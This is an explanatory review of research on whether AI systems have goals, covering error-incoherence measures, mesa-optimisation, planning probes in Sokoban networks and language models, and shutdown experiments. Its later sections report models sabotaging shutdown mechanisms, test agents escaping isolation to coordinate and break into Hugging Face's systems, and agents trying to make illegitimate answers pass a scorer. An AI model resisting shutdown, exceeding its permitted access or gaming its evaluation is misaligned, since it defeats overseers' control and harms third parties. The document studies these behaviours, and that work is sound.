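This kind of ranking may depend more on where we usually see a thing than on its goals. A reader commenting on *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* objected that a thermostat seems to pursue a goal coherently only in the narrow range of situations it was built for.

Hägele and colleagues replaced these impressions with a measurement. They gave a model the same task many times and split its error into two parts:

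Error = Bias² + Variance.

*Bias* is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, so it measures the mistake the model makes every time. *Variance* is how much the answers differ from one attempt to the next. The measure, now called *error-incoherence*, is the total variance over all the questions divided by the total error. It is 0 if the model always makes the same mistakes and 1 if its mistakes are all inconsistent.

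For programming tasks, they scored each automatic test of the model's code as 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, and compared the results with a perfect score. The table shows this calculation for a single test.

| How often the code passes | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Never | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Half the time | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 9 times in 10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

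So for a single test, error-incoherence equals the pass rate. A model that rarely fails gets a high incoherence score even if it fails the same way each time.

The experiments tested Claude Sonnet 4 from Anthropic, o3-mini and o4-mini from OpenAI, and the Qwen3 family of open models, usually with at least 30 attempts per question. The tasks included MMLU, the harder science questions in GPQA, real programming problems from SWE-bench, and multiple-choice questions about AI safety, such as whether the model would accept being disconnected. For multiple-choice questions, Hägele and colleagues used a version of the split that works with probabilities, and they report that other versions gave similar results.

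Their clearest finding was that, in every setting, error-incoherence was higher on questions where the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. These questions also tended to be harder, so the researchers compared attempts at the same question as well. The longer half of the attempts was substantially more incoherent than the shorter half, although about equally accurate. This doesn't show that long reasoning causes inconsistency, since a model might reason for longer because it has several competing answers.

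Deliberately giving the models a larger reasoning budget, by contrast, slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. Hägele and colleagues think the larger budget may help models notice and correct their mistakes.

The results for model size were mixed. On easy MMLU questions, larger Qwen3 models were less incoherent. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed level or rose, but the trend was noisy. Some of the rise could come from how the measure is calculated, because a model's score on a question rises from 0 when it goes from never answering correctly to sometimes doing so.

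The researchers also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped surface. They then had each network generate its own steps. As the networks got larger, their bias fell faster than their variance. Hägele and colleagues take this to mean that the networks learned the right objective faster than they learned to pursue it reliably.

Averaging several attempts reduces variance but does not change bias. If the code passes half the time, averaging five attempts cuts the variance from 0.25 to 0.05 and the error-incoherence from 0.5 to about 0.17. Hägele and colleagues confirmed the effect with o4-mini on GPQA. But a system often can't average actions it takes in the world, such as sending an email.

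### Industrial accidents or hidden schemes?

Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of a wrong goal. In their blog post's example, an AI means to run a nuclear power station but gets distracted by French poetry, and the reactor melts down.

A critical post, *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, argues that this conclusion relies on confusing two meanings of "incoherence". In ordinary English, an incoherent agent can't carry out a plan, but the paper uses the word for the share of a model's error that comes from variance. The post gives the example of a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001, which would be almost perfectly "incoherent" but would hardly ever fail. A broken model that gives the same answer to every question would be perfectly coherent by this measure.

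The post also criticises the paper's abstract for emphasising the cases in which larger models were more incoherent, when most comparisons showed no change or the opposite. In the bowl experiment, the small networks failed because they weren't good enough at the task, not because they were pursuing a different goal.

A co-author replied that the word "coherence" had been confusing and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" instead. In a longer reply, Sohl-Dickstein apologised for the blog post, which he said the team had written too hastily, but defended the paper. He accepted the example of the broken model. He thought the model with tiny bias would be much better to have, because any unintended goal it pursued would at least vary between runs. He argued that a secretly scheming model would consistently bring about an outcome its developers didn't want, so its scheming would show up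 as bias.

That is true only of a schemer that acts every time. Suppose a programming agent deliberately breaks the same test for the same reason, but only the one time in ten when it thinks nobody is checking. As the last row of the table shows, its error-incoherence is 0.9, the same as that of an agent that is careless one time in ten. Other readers of *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* made related objections. One noted that the best strategy in many games is to be unpredictable, so a measure that treats variation as noise could misclassify very skilful behaviour.

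Another post, *The Hot Mess Paper Conflates Three Distinct Failure Modes*, argues that at least three kinds of failure, with different causes and remedies, contribute to the same score.

Hägele and colleagues also divide bias into two kinds. A model can systematically miss its training objective, or that objective can differ from what the developers intended. They believe their tasks involved no serious mismatch of the second kind, but they worry that where one exists, it would come to dominate the errors as models improve. So even by their own account, the results do little to reassure a developer who may have rewarded the wrong thing.

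After the criticism, the team revised the blog post, which now describes the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence as "inconsistent". The finding about length has held up better, and even the critical post says the paper could honestly have reported it.

### Why the results don't conflict

The horse and kayak example shows how both studies could be right about the same model. For the consistent model in the first table, the utility function predicts the usual choice in all three pairs, which is a perfect fit. But if the outcome with the higher average utility counts as the right answer, the model is wrong 24% of the time in two of the pairs and 8% of the time in the third, and its error-incoherence over the three is 0.78. Mazeika and colleagues average over the variation between attempts, whereas Hägele and colleagues measure it.

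The studies also used very different tasks. A model can choose between a horse and a kayak by answering with a single letter, while fixing a program can take dozens of actions, and a small early mistake can affect all the later ones. A model could easily have a stable ranking of outcomes and still be erratic over a long task. Error-incoherence also describes only a system's errors. A system that achieved its goal in 99 runs out of 100 and failed at random in the other would have very high error-incoherence, despite being extremely goal-directed.

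Consistent behavior isn't enough to show that a system has a goal either. Grace's robot with a huge number of reflexes would do the same thing every time it was in the same hallway. A language model that had learned that Sydney is Australia's capital would make that mistake on every attempt. Hägele and colleagues' measure would count the mistake as bias, just as it would count the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. On the other hand, the models in the block-building evaluation were trying to build tall towers, even when they measured the blocks carelessly.

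### What a developer could learn from consistency

A developer who wanted a system without goals should take a well-fitting utility function as a warning. The fit means the system can rank a wide range of outcomes consistently, and someone could connect that ranking to software that plans and acts. A poor fit is much less informative. A small model may not understand the questions, and a system with one narrow goal, such as winning at Go, might have no stable preference between a horse and a kayak.

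She also couldn't remove goals just by training the rankings away. Mazeika and colleagues fine-tuned a small Llama model to match the choices of a simulated citizens' assembly. They report that this reduced the model's political bias and carried over to new questions. The same method could presumably train a model to choose each option half the time. That model would appear to have no preferences, but the training might have changed only how it answers questions about preferences.

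The fitted function would be more useful as a source of candidate goals for the other tests, since it ranks 500 outcomes. For example, if a model says it strongly prefers that nobody delete its weights, the developer could put it in a simulation where its actions affect whether the weights are deleted, then see whether it behaves differently when its actions no longer affect this.

Hägele and colleagues' method could help with the simulation, because it requires many attempts at the same task. But she would have to read the failed attempts as well as calculate their variance. If one attempt in ten fails, she needs to know whether the failures have anything in common.

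## Looking for plans and goals inside a network

Developers can inspect every number in a network they have trained, including its *activations*, the numbers it computes as it processes an input. So in principle they don't have to infer its goals from behaviour alone, but they need to know what a goal would look like in those numbers.

In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues proposed looking for an internal search process. They call a system an *optimiser* if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimiser, because its designer, rather than anything inside the cap, searched for a way to do so.

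Training is itself a search through possible settings of a network's weights. It often finds a network that does no searching of its own, such as one that labels photographs. If it finds a network that does search, the result is called learned optimisation, or *mesa-optimisation* in the terminology of Hubinger and colleagues. That network has an objective that no programmer wrote down, and its success in training may fit several different objectives, as in the coin and maze experiments.

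### When a search is worth learning

Hubinger and colleagues expected learned optimisation mainly where tasks are varied. Noughts and crosses doesn't need it, since a few simple rules are enough for perfect play. They explain the effect of variety with a toy model, in which training has a fixed amount of optimisation to spend, *P*. They measure this in bits, and each bit halves the number of options left. Training can spend all of *P* on preparing responses to *N* different kinds of situation. Or it can spend part of it, *f*(*x*), on building a search that adds *x* bits in whatever situation the network meets. Each situation then gets

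(*P* − *f*(*x*))/*N* + *x*.

Suppose *P* is 1,000, and building a search worth 5 bits uses 500 of it. With 10 kinds of situation, prepared responses alone provide 100 bits per kind, compared with 55 if the search is built. With 1,000 kinds, prepared responses alone provide 1 bit per kind, compared with 5.5 with the search. Building the search gives the better result once there are more than 100 kinds. The model assumes that every kind of situation needs a completely different response, and Hubinger and colleagues admit that many of its simplifications are questionable.

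They also expected a preference for simple solutions to favour search, because a general method for solving mazes takes less space to write down than a list of every turn in one long maze. A network that can store intermediate results has more time to search. Penalising the network for computing time should discourage search.

### Behaviour or structure?

On this definition, whether a system is an optimiser depends on its structure. Other researchers think goal-directedness has to be about behaviour, because behaviour makes a system dangerous or safe. The blog post *Goal-Directedness and Behavior, Redux* argues that when we call a system goal-directed, we care about a range of possible behaviours, which we don't yet understand very well. It also points out that even a structural definition would limit how the system can behave.

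The two sides disagree less than they seem to. The post accepts that testers will probably have to look inside a system, since this may be the only practical way to find out what it will do. Hubinger and colleagues care about search because they expect it to produce coherent behaviour in new situations, though they say in a footnote that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for this. Shah's program that searches for actions beginning with the letter A suggests that it isn't sufficient.

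The difference matters more if a system might be hiding something. A commenter on the post objected that a system with a goal could temporarily behave in any way it was physically capable of, for instance to deceive people. The author replied that it would eventually have to behave in a goal-directed way to achieve its goal. This is a fair defence of the definition, but a developer wants to know about the goal before the system acts on it, so she may want structural evidence even if she agrees that behaviour is what matters.

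### Finding plans in a box-pushing network

The best direct evidence that training can produce a planner comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares. The player can't pull boxes, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable.

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) examines a network that plays on an 8-by-8 board with four boxes and four targets. The network learned by *model-free* reinforcement learning, meaning that its developers gave it neither an explicit model of how moves change the board nor a procedure for trying out moves in advance. Earlier researchers had found that networks of this type solve more levels if they get extra time to compute before moving. The networks may use that time to plan, but the improvement could have another explanation.

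Bush and colleagues say a system is planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is guided by them when it acts. They guessed that a Sokoban plan might consist of answers to two questions about each square: from which direction will the player next step onto it, and in which direction will the player next push a box off it? The answer to each is up, down, left, right or never. An observer can learn the answers only by watching the rest of the game, so a network that represents them mid-game is representing its own future moves.

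The researchers then trained linear probes to read the answers from the network's activations. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a fixed weight and adds up the results to get a score for each answer. With five possible answers and 32 activations per square in each layer, a probe that looks at one square has only 5 × 32 = 160 weights, which is very few for working out a route. As a check, the researchers trained similar probes on the board position instead of the activations. These did far worse, so the network itself must have computed most of the information that the first probes read.

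The probes' answers, drawn on the board, usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, several at a time. Sometimes the network seemed to start on an obvious route, detect that it was blocked and switch to a longer one. The researchers also made the player stand still for the first five steps of a game, which gave the network 15 extra rounds of computation. The decoded plans became more accurate over these rounds.

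Bush and colleagues edited the plans to check whether the network used them. They built levels with a short route, which the network normally took, and a longer one. They added the probe's weights for "never" to the activations on the short route, and the weights for the appropriate direction to the activations at the start of the long one. An edit succeeded if the network then solved the level by the long route. The table gives the success rates over 200 levels of each kind, with edits that added random vectors for comparison.

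| Layer edited | Player's route | Player's route, random edit | Box's route | Box's route, random edit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random edits varied widely in how often they worked, and some worked quite often, but the real edits did much better in nearly every case. In the examples the researchers examined, the decoded plans also changed to the long route. This is strong evidence that the network acts on its plans.

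Bush and colleagues also examined copies of the network saved every million moves during the first 50 million moves of training. The more clearly plans could be read from a copy's activations, the more extra levels it solved when it had time to think. The correlation is strong, but many things improve together during training, so it is weaker evidence than the edits.

### How the network builds a route

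In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out much of how another network of the same type plans. Each of its three layers has 32 *channels*, which are grids of numbers laid out like the board. The researchers inspected all 96 by hand and found that 59 hold parts of routes. For example, if a box has to go down twice and then right twice, a "down" channel is active on the first two squares of the route and a "right" channel on the next two. Some channels are for moves that come much later, so two boxes can pass through the same square in different directions at different times without their plans getting mixed up.

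The network starts a plan by marking squares near the boxes and targets. It then copies each mark to the next square, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. The connections for going straight are stronger than those for turning, so routes tend to turn only when they can't continue straight. At an obstacle the network produces negative numbers, and the same copying process carries these back along the route. This erases the last few steps, so another route can take over.

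If a box has two possible routes, the one with the stronger marks suppresses the other. Taufeeque and colleagues tested this on a level with two equally good routes. Normally one route quickly suppressed the other, but when the researchers cut the connections between the "down" and "right" channels, both stayed active.

They also tested whether the network depends on these channels. Erasing what the 59 route channels had stored from earlier rounds cut the solve rate by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Doing the same to only 37 randomly chosen route channels, to match the size of the other group, still cut it by 41.3%. The researchers also used their understanding of the network to improve it. It had trained only on 10-by-10 boards, and they got it to solve a 40-by-40 level by making the copying connections 1.4 times as strong.

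Taufeeque and colleagues say that probes find a "predictive, not causal" representation of the plan. A probe gives weight to anything that helps it predict the answer, including channels that are only correlated with the plan. They compared how often editing the channels directly and editing with probes could make the network choose a different move. For the player's path, direct edits worked 53.2% of the time and probe edits 20.7%. But for the boxes' paths, the figures were 86.3% and 82.5%, so those probes must have found something close to the real plan.

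### Does the network have a goal?

Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that their work settles whether learned optimisers that act on goals exist. The network they studied certainly does something very like a search that nobody programmed. Whether it has an objective in Hubinger and colleagues' sense is less clear, because the same numbers represent the route and serve as a rough score for it.

These scores differ slightly from the reward used in training. The network lost 0.1 points for every step, so shorter routes earned more, but the route channels don't record length. The network usually takes the shorter route only because the copying process connects that route to the target sooner. Taufeeque and colleagues used this to make the network take the longer of two routes.

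This case should worry a developer who wants a system without goals, because the network learned to plan even though nobody asked for a planner. But it plans to get boxes onto targets, which is what the developers rewarded, so the case is only weak evidence that training can produce a goal nobody requested. The CoinRun network, which ran past the coin to the end of the level, is better evidence of that.

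### Why this network learned to plan

The network's design suits route-finding. Before every move, it passes the position through its three layers three times, using the same weights each time. It also carries its memory from one move to the next, so it can build a long route even if each round adds only a few squares. Its memory has the same layout as the board, and it applies the same weights at every square, so once it has learned to copy a mark one square to the right, it can do so anywhere.

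These are close to the conditions that Hubinger and colleagues had listed six years earlier, and Sokoban levels vary so much that prepared responses are a poor substitute for planning. But Bush and colleagues report evidence of planning in a version without the repeated rounds, and in a ResNet, a standard design with no memory of this kind. They also found planning in a second game, Mini PacMan. A developer who avoided repeated rounds and memory might make planning less likely, but couldn't count on preventing it. Bush and colleagues say it is still unclear whether a generic network can learn to plan in a generic environment.

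### A language model's map of a grid

Language models are harder to search because they have many more activations and nothing in them is laid out like a board. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* looked for maps and plans inside GPT-OSS-20B as it navigated to a goal square.

The grids came in five sizes, from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15, and ranged from completely open to maze-like. The model always chose an optimal move on the open grids, but only 66.6% of the time in the mazes. Its performance did not change significantly when the researchers rotated or reflected the grids, or swapped the start and the goal. This suggests that it was responding to the task rather than to quirks of a particular layout.

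The researchers trained probes to identify whether each square held the player, the goal, a wall or open floor. On 11-by-11 grids, a linear probe was right 39.1% of the time, while a probe made from a small neural network was right 75.7% of the time. The resulting maps often missed walls, and they marked several squares around the goal's true position as the goal. Still, the best guesses for the positions of the player and the goal were less than two squares off on average, even on the largest grids.

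A move that looks foolish might be sensible given a model's mistaken representation of the grid, and the maps provide a new way to test this. The researchers worked out the best moves on the true grid and on the decoded map, then compared both with the model's moves.

| Grid size | Best moves on the true grid | Best moves on the decoded map | Mistakes that were best moves on the decoded map |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
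| 7 × 7 | 97.3% | 90.1% | 48.3% |
| 9 × 9 | 95.2% | 88.2% | 42.4% |
| 11 × 11 | 84.1% | 77.3% | 74.2% |
| 13 × 13 | 79.4% | 78.5% | 64.5% |
| 15 × 15 | 78.7% | 78.5% | 60.1% |

On average, 57.9% of the model's mistakes would have been good moves if the decoded map had been right. The researchers take this as evidence that many mistakes came from a poor picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness. That would help separate inability from lack of effort, which is a problem for behavioural tests. But with only four directions to choose from, some mistakes will look like good moves on a slightly wrong map by chance. The true grid also fitted the model's moves at least as well as the decoded map did at every grid size, which is odd if the map shows what the model believed.

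The researchers suspect the fault lies in reducing each blurry map to one position for the player and one for the goal. When they allowed several candidate positions, the maps explained more moves than the true grid did. Some of that improvement is expected anyway, because more candidates give a move more chances to count as correct.

### Before and after reasoning

GPT-OSS-20B writes out its reasoning before it moves, so the researchers could probe it before and after. The accuracy of the decoded map fell from about 75% before reasoning to 60% after. A second type of probe, which predicted the model's next ten moves at once, got the first one right 41.5% of the time before reasoning and 66.5% after.

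For longer stretches, the probe instead did better before reasoning than after it. Before reasoning, it predicted the first five moves correctly in 7.3% of cases, compared with about 0.1% for random guessing. But routes often continue in the same direction, so a probe that recognised only the general direction could easily beat random guessing.

The researchers suggest that reasoning shifts the model's focus from the overall grid and route towards the immediate choice. The model may also have less need to store its route in the activations they probed once it has written the route down.

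They then tried editing the activations, as Bush and colleagues had done. They ran the model on a grid and on a version with the player or the goal moved, and copied activations between the two runs. This changed the model's choices only when they edited all the layers at once, and only at the text of the grid or just before the model's answer. Editing one layer at the kind of position where the probes had read the map didn't change the choices. These preliminary experiments leave open whether the model uses the information the probes found.

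### Sorting networks by how they were trained

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, tried to avoid guessing what a plan looks like by training a classifier to recognise what kind of reward a policy was trained on. A *sparse* reward comes in only a few situations, while a *dense* reward comes in most. A policy that does well on a sparse reward probably has to look far ahead. They therefore treat signs that a policy was trained on sparse reward as signs of goal-directedness.

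Their score compares how likely a policy is under two ways of producing policies, one of which they consider more goal-directed. If the classifier has seen equal numbers of both and gives a probability *p* that a policy came from the more goal-directed source, then

G = *p* / (1 − *p*).

A probability of 0.8 gives a score of 4, meaning the policy is four times as likely to come from that source as from the other.

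The first test used 10,000 small artificial worlds, each with ten states and four actions. Half of the policies were optimal for some randomly chosen reward, and the other half were random. The most useful clue for telling them apart was whether a policy chose actions that kept it in the same state. The reward-seeking policies did this less and reached more states.

Xu and Rivera then fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B, an open language model from Meta, on maths problems. One version received feedback on every token and another on only one random token. They trained a classifier on the activations of both versions and tested it on models fine-tuned on a different set of problems. The classifier ranked the models trained on one token as the most sparse, followed by those trained on ten tokens and then those trained on every token.

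The classifier clearly detected something about the training, but it is doubtful that this was goal-directedness. A model that gets feedback on one word in a solution still only has to predict that word, so this training encourages looking ahead no more than feedback on every word does. Xu and Rivera describe the two kinds of feedback only as analogous to sparse and dense rewards, and call their results preliminary. Rajcic and Søgaard also question the link between sparsity and goals. To test that link, researchers would need networks whose goals were already known, perhaps because someone had planted them.

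### What probes can miss

If the researchers had tried only linear probes on GPT-OSS-20B, they might have concluded that the model had hardly any map of the grid. A probe's failure is therefore weak evidence that the information is missing. A more powerful probe may compute the answer itself, which would make the information seem present when it is not. The researchers tried to rule this out by testing plan probes of three sizes. The largest did not do consistently better, though it probably would have if the probes had been solving the grids themselves.

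A network may contain information that it doesn't use. Someone could work out the weather from an accountant's diary, but this wouldn't mean the weather affected her accounts. The best check is to edit the information inside the network and see whether its behavior changes. This has shown convincingly that the Sokoban network uses its plans, but has not yet done the same for the language model's map.

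A probe also finds only what somebody has trained it to find. Bush and colleagues could make a good guess about what to look for because Sokoban takes place on a grid and a plan has to specify where the boxes go. The map probes for GPT-OSS-20B had no label for a key, so they could not have revealed the model's attraction to useless keys, which the researchers discovered by watching what it did. Taufeeque and colleagues needed fewer guesses because they could look at every channel, but 21 of the 96 channels remain unexplained. Doing the same for GPT-OSS-20B would mean inspecting 2,880 activations for each token at every layer.

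Developers' most serious difficulty is that a plan for one task is different from a lasting goal. GPT-OSS-20B's goal, like GPT-4's in the "banana" test, came from the prompt. To find a lasting goal, researchers would have to identify something in the model that stays the same across tasks and influences its plans in each. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* proposes tests for this kind of mechanism, in which researchers would intervene on a system to find out whether it stores and stabilises information about a goal. The Sokoban network comes closer to having a lasting goal, since its tendency to put boxes on targets is built into its weights, but it can only play Sokoban and so has no opportunity to pursue that goal elsewhere.

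### Larger models

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* cites several studies in which language models chose a later part of their output before producing the words in between. One of these studies looked inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. Taufeeque and colleagues point out that the study's explanations hold only for the prompts it analysed, whereas an explanation based on a network's weights applies to every input. Choosing a word in advance is also a very short plan, and is little evidence about whether a model has goals that last from one conversation to the next.

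The GPT-OSS-20B researchers also tested GPT-5.1-Thinking, a more capable OpenAI model, on grids that were partly hidden. It often retraced its steps unnecessarily and walked towards dead ends it had already seen. The researchers tested only its behaviour, so they could not tell whether it had a poor internal map or was using a good one poorly. OpenAI has not released the model's weights, so outside researchers can't probe its activations unless the company gives them access.

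## Inferring goals from misbehaviour in experiments and incidents

When an AI system does something that nobody wanted, its developers need to know what it was trying to achieve, because the remedy depends on it. Clearer instructions may be enough for a model that misunderstood its user, but they won't help much with a model that is pursuing a different goal. No test for goals is generally accepted, so investigators have had to rely on what the system did, what it wrote while doing it, and whatever experiments they had time to run.

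### Models that avoid being switched off

In *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* (2025), Palisade Research, an organisation that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, gave models a series of maths problems. Partway through, the models received a message that asking for the next problem would shut down their machine. Some models sabotaged the shutdown mechanism and carried on. OpenAI's o3 did this frequently and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro less often.

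Palisade then made the instructions more explicit. In one version, it asked the model to allow the shutdown even if the model had not finished. In a stricter version, it told the model that it must allow the shutdown, and in the strictest it added that this took priority over any other instruction. Clearer wording reduced the resistance, but OpenAI's reasoning models still often failed to comply.

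A later paper by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade covered thirteen models, and counted a model as resisting if it answered further problems after the shutdown warning. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) reports that the three most capable models (o3, GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4) resisted between 88% and 95% of the time, and accepts this as some evidence that some leading systems resist shutdown in some situations. It also points out that the experiment involved no significant harm, and that most of the results for twelve of the thirteen models could count as evidence against widespread resistance.

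A system that stops people from switching it off is the standard example of instrumental convergence, so the results attracted a lot of attention. But they don't show what goals the models had, if any.

### Clearer instructions

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda looked for a more ordinary explanation in Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity* (2025). They built a similar experiment in which the shutdown warning came with the third maths problem and Gemini 2.5 Pro could submit its answers only at the end, so obeying the warning meant failing the task. They ran each version 1,000 times and counted the model as complying only if its next action after the warning was to ask for the next problem.

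| What the model was told | Complied at once |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing about shutdown until the warning | 7% |
| In advance, that it must allow a shutdown | 84% |
| That allowing shutdown takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| The same, and that a newer model will replace it after a wipe | 100% |
| To shut down only after finishing the task | 100% |

In the 93% of runs outside the first row's 7%, Gemini often tried to submit its answers early or save its work, which Palisade would not have counted as sabotage. With the advance warning, some of the remaining failures were more worrying, because the model tried to inspect or disable the shutdown mechanism.

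Rajamanoharan and Nanda read what Gemini wrote just after the shutdown message in the runs with an advance warning. Whenever it failed to comply, it wrote that it had to find a way to finish the task, or at least to keep its progress. In 89% of these failures, it also wrote that the shutdown message might be part of the real challenge. They concluded that it was unclear to the model which of two conflicting instructions took priority, and tested this by making the priority clear. The clearer instructions ended the resistance in Gemini, and also in OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini over 500 runs each.

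Even with no failures in 1,000 runs, the true failure rate could be as high as about 0.3%. Google DeepMind also doesn't claim that its wording would work in other environments.

### What each explanation predicts

The experiments help distinguish three explanations: the model might value its own survival, be determined to finish the task, or be unsure what the user wants. The table shows what a strong form of each would predict.

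| Change to the experiment | Values survival | Determined to finish | Unsure what the user wants |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shutdown comes after the task | Resists | Complies | Complies |
| Shutdown clearly has priority | Resists | Resists | Complies |
| Shutdown has priority and means replacement | Resists more | Resists | Complies |

Gemini, o3 and o4-mini complied every time in all three cases, as predicted by the explanation that they had been unsure what the user wanted. The case in which shutdown came after the task is particularly useful because it removed the conflict between shutting down and finishing the task without changing the wording of the original instructions. A tester does much the same when breaking the link between a mouse's position and the cheese.

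Palisade's results are harder to explain by ambiguous instructions. OpenAI's models still resisted shutdown when told that the instruction to allow it took priority over literally any other instruction, which is hardly ambiguous. Rajamanoharan and Nanda tried Palisade's clarified prompts in their own environment and confirmed that they worked less well than the Google DeepMind wording. One difference is that that wording also told the model to keep asking for problems. Gemini had sometimes done nothing, treating this as the way to accept a shutdown, and the strict measure counted this as a failure. But that kind of misunderstanding can't explain cases in which a model sabotaged the shutdown mechanism.

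So a tendency to finish the task probably plays some part, in addition to any uncertainty. One of Palisade's researchers has said that Palisade never claimed a survival drive, and agrees with Nanda that the resistance comes substantially from something like a drive to complete tasks. But the researcher was still not satisfied with this explanation, because researchers don't have a good understanding of these motivations or of how training shapes them.

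A weak preference for survival would also fit the results, if instructions normally outweigh it. To detect one, researchers would need a case in which the model could easily avoid a shutdown, had no instructions about shutdown, and had no task that depended on avoiding it. Rajamanoharan and Nanda accept that both sets of results leave room for such a mild preference, but they think this environment is too sensitive to wording to measure it.

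### Does it matter why the model wanted to stay on?

A commenter on the reanalysis thought it missed the point. The commenter's concern was that a model works out that staying on would help it finish its task, as it would help with almost any goal. An explicit instruction can override that reasoning in one case, but developers can't write an instruction for every harmful shortcut a capable system might discover.

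The reply from Google DeepMind's side distinguished a narrow form of this reasoning from a general one. A model might avoid shutdown because it would interrupt the current task, or because training has made the model seek to preserve itself whenever it has the choice. The narrow form explains everything in the experiment, so the experiment provides no evidence of the general one. The commenter answered that the general form needs nothing extra, because a model that thinks harder will notice that staying on is useful for more and more tasks. A reader commenting on Palisade's post *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* similarly suggested that resisting shutdown for the sake of the current task is a short-sighted precursor of self-preservation.

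Both sides have a point, but they are answering different questions. Someone who wants to know whether a system is dangerous may not care whether it resists shutdown to finish maths problems or simply to keep running. A developer who wants a system without goals of its own should care a lot. If the resistance depends on the task, it should disappear when she takes away the task, as it did here, whereas a general drive to resist shutdown would remain.

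Some experimental results have even more possible explanations. In April, Fortune (2026) described University of California research in which models acted to preserve other models. The researchers suggested that the models might be reproducing patterns from human writing, avoiding harm to other agents in general, or showing something like solidarity among AI systems. It would help to know whether a model would do the same for a person or a simple program in the same position.

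### The break-in at Hugging Face

The shutdown experiments took place in a small artificial environment that researchers could rerun as often as they liked. In July 2026, investigators faced a much harder case after AI agents being tested at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether a model can exploit known security flaws. The instructions required each agent to use one specified flaw, but this was impossible for an estimated 30–40% of the target programs. The agents were meant to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those took part in the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released to the public.

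Early accounts gave a simple motive. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had searched Hugging Face's datasets for answers that would let them pass the test. OpenAI's technical report, published in August, describes the agents' actions as a byproduct of attempts to solve the evaluations and says that agents inferred that Hugging Face might host relevant models, datasets and solutions.

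METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded, more specifically, that the agents mainly wanted to understand the scorer, the program that would mark their work, rather than to steal the answers. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI. They had over 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts of what individual agents did and wrote to themselves.

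Within hours, the agents had found a way to produce the right answer to any of their tasks. But the ExploitGym paper had led them to believe that the scorer would also check how they got the answer. They wanted to learn how the scorer worked so that they could make an illegitimate answer look legitimate, and they hoped that Hugging Face held records that would help.

The agents were wrong about the check. OpenAI's version of the test didn't include one, so any agent could have got full marks by submitting the right answer it already had. Someone who saw only the agents' actions would have been baffled that they broke into another company instead. Their behaviour makes sense as an attempt to get a good score only if we also know what they believed.

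### How METR inferred the motive

To estimate how common each motive was, METR used other AI agents to read the transcripts of 100 agents from the hour when the most agents joined. An agent could have several motives.

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
| --- | --- |
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
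| Seeing what might turn up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program under attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

At least 86 of the agents had both of the top two reasons, so the difference between 97 and 89 is weak evidence of which mattered more. METR also had the AI analysts pick a main motive for each agent. They picked learning about the scorer for around 60 agents, and getting solutions or records of other attempts for roughly 30. For the two motives to tie, about 15 agents would have to be misclassified, all in the same direction. That could have happened, because an agent that wanted records of other attempts might have wanted them for clues about the scorer, or the reverse. METR says the two motives are often ambiguous.

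Other evidence supports METR's conclusion. Many agents were already very confident that their task had no legitimate solution, so they had little reason to look for one. Agents also became less interested in Hugging Face when the search produced nothing useful about the scorer. One agent that had coordinated much of the earlier work seemed to lose interest after others found no connection between Hugging Face and the test programs. This looks like the kind of adaptation that Kenton and colleagues test for. It is a poor experiment, though, because that agent's transcript ends soon afterwards and many agents stopped running at about the same time, for reasons METR could not establish.

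METR says that the attack "seemed primarily motivated" by understanding the scorer, but warns that nobody had time to check the classifications in detail. The AI analysts ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, and they often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. METR noticed no specific lies from the analysts, but it was not confident that it would have and could not rule out that they had lied. The finding that the agents were trying to get a passing score is therefore much more reliable than the ranking of the two motives.

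### The task, the score and other agents

In its summary of the incident, OpenAI calls the agents' actions misaligned with the goals of the assigned tasks. This seems more accurate than saying that the agents were pursuing their assigned task by unwanted means. The task was to exploit a program through a specified flaw. An agent that concludes this is impossible and then tries to fool the scorer has switched from pursuing the task to pursuing the score.

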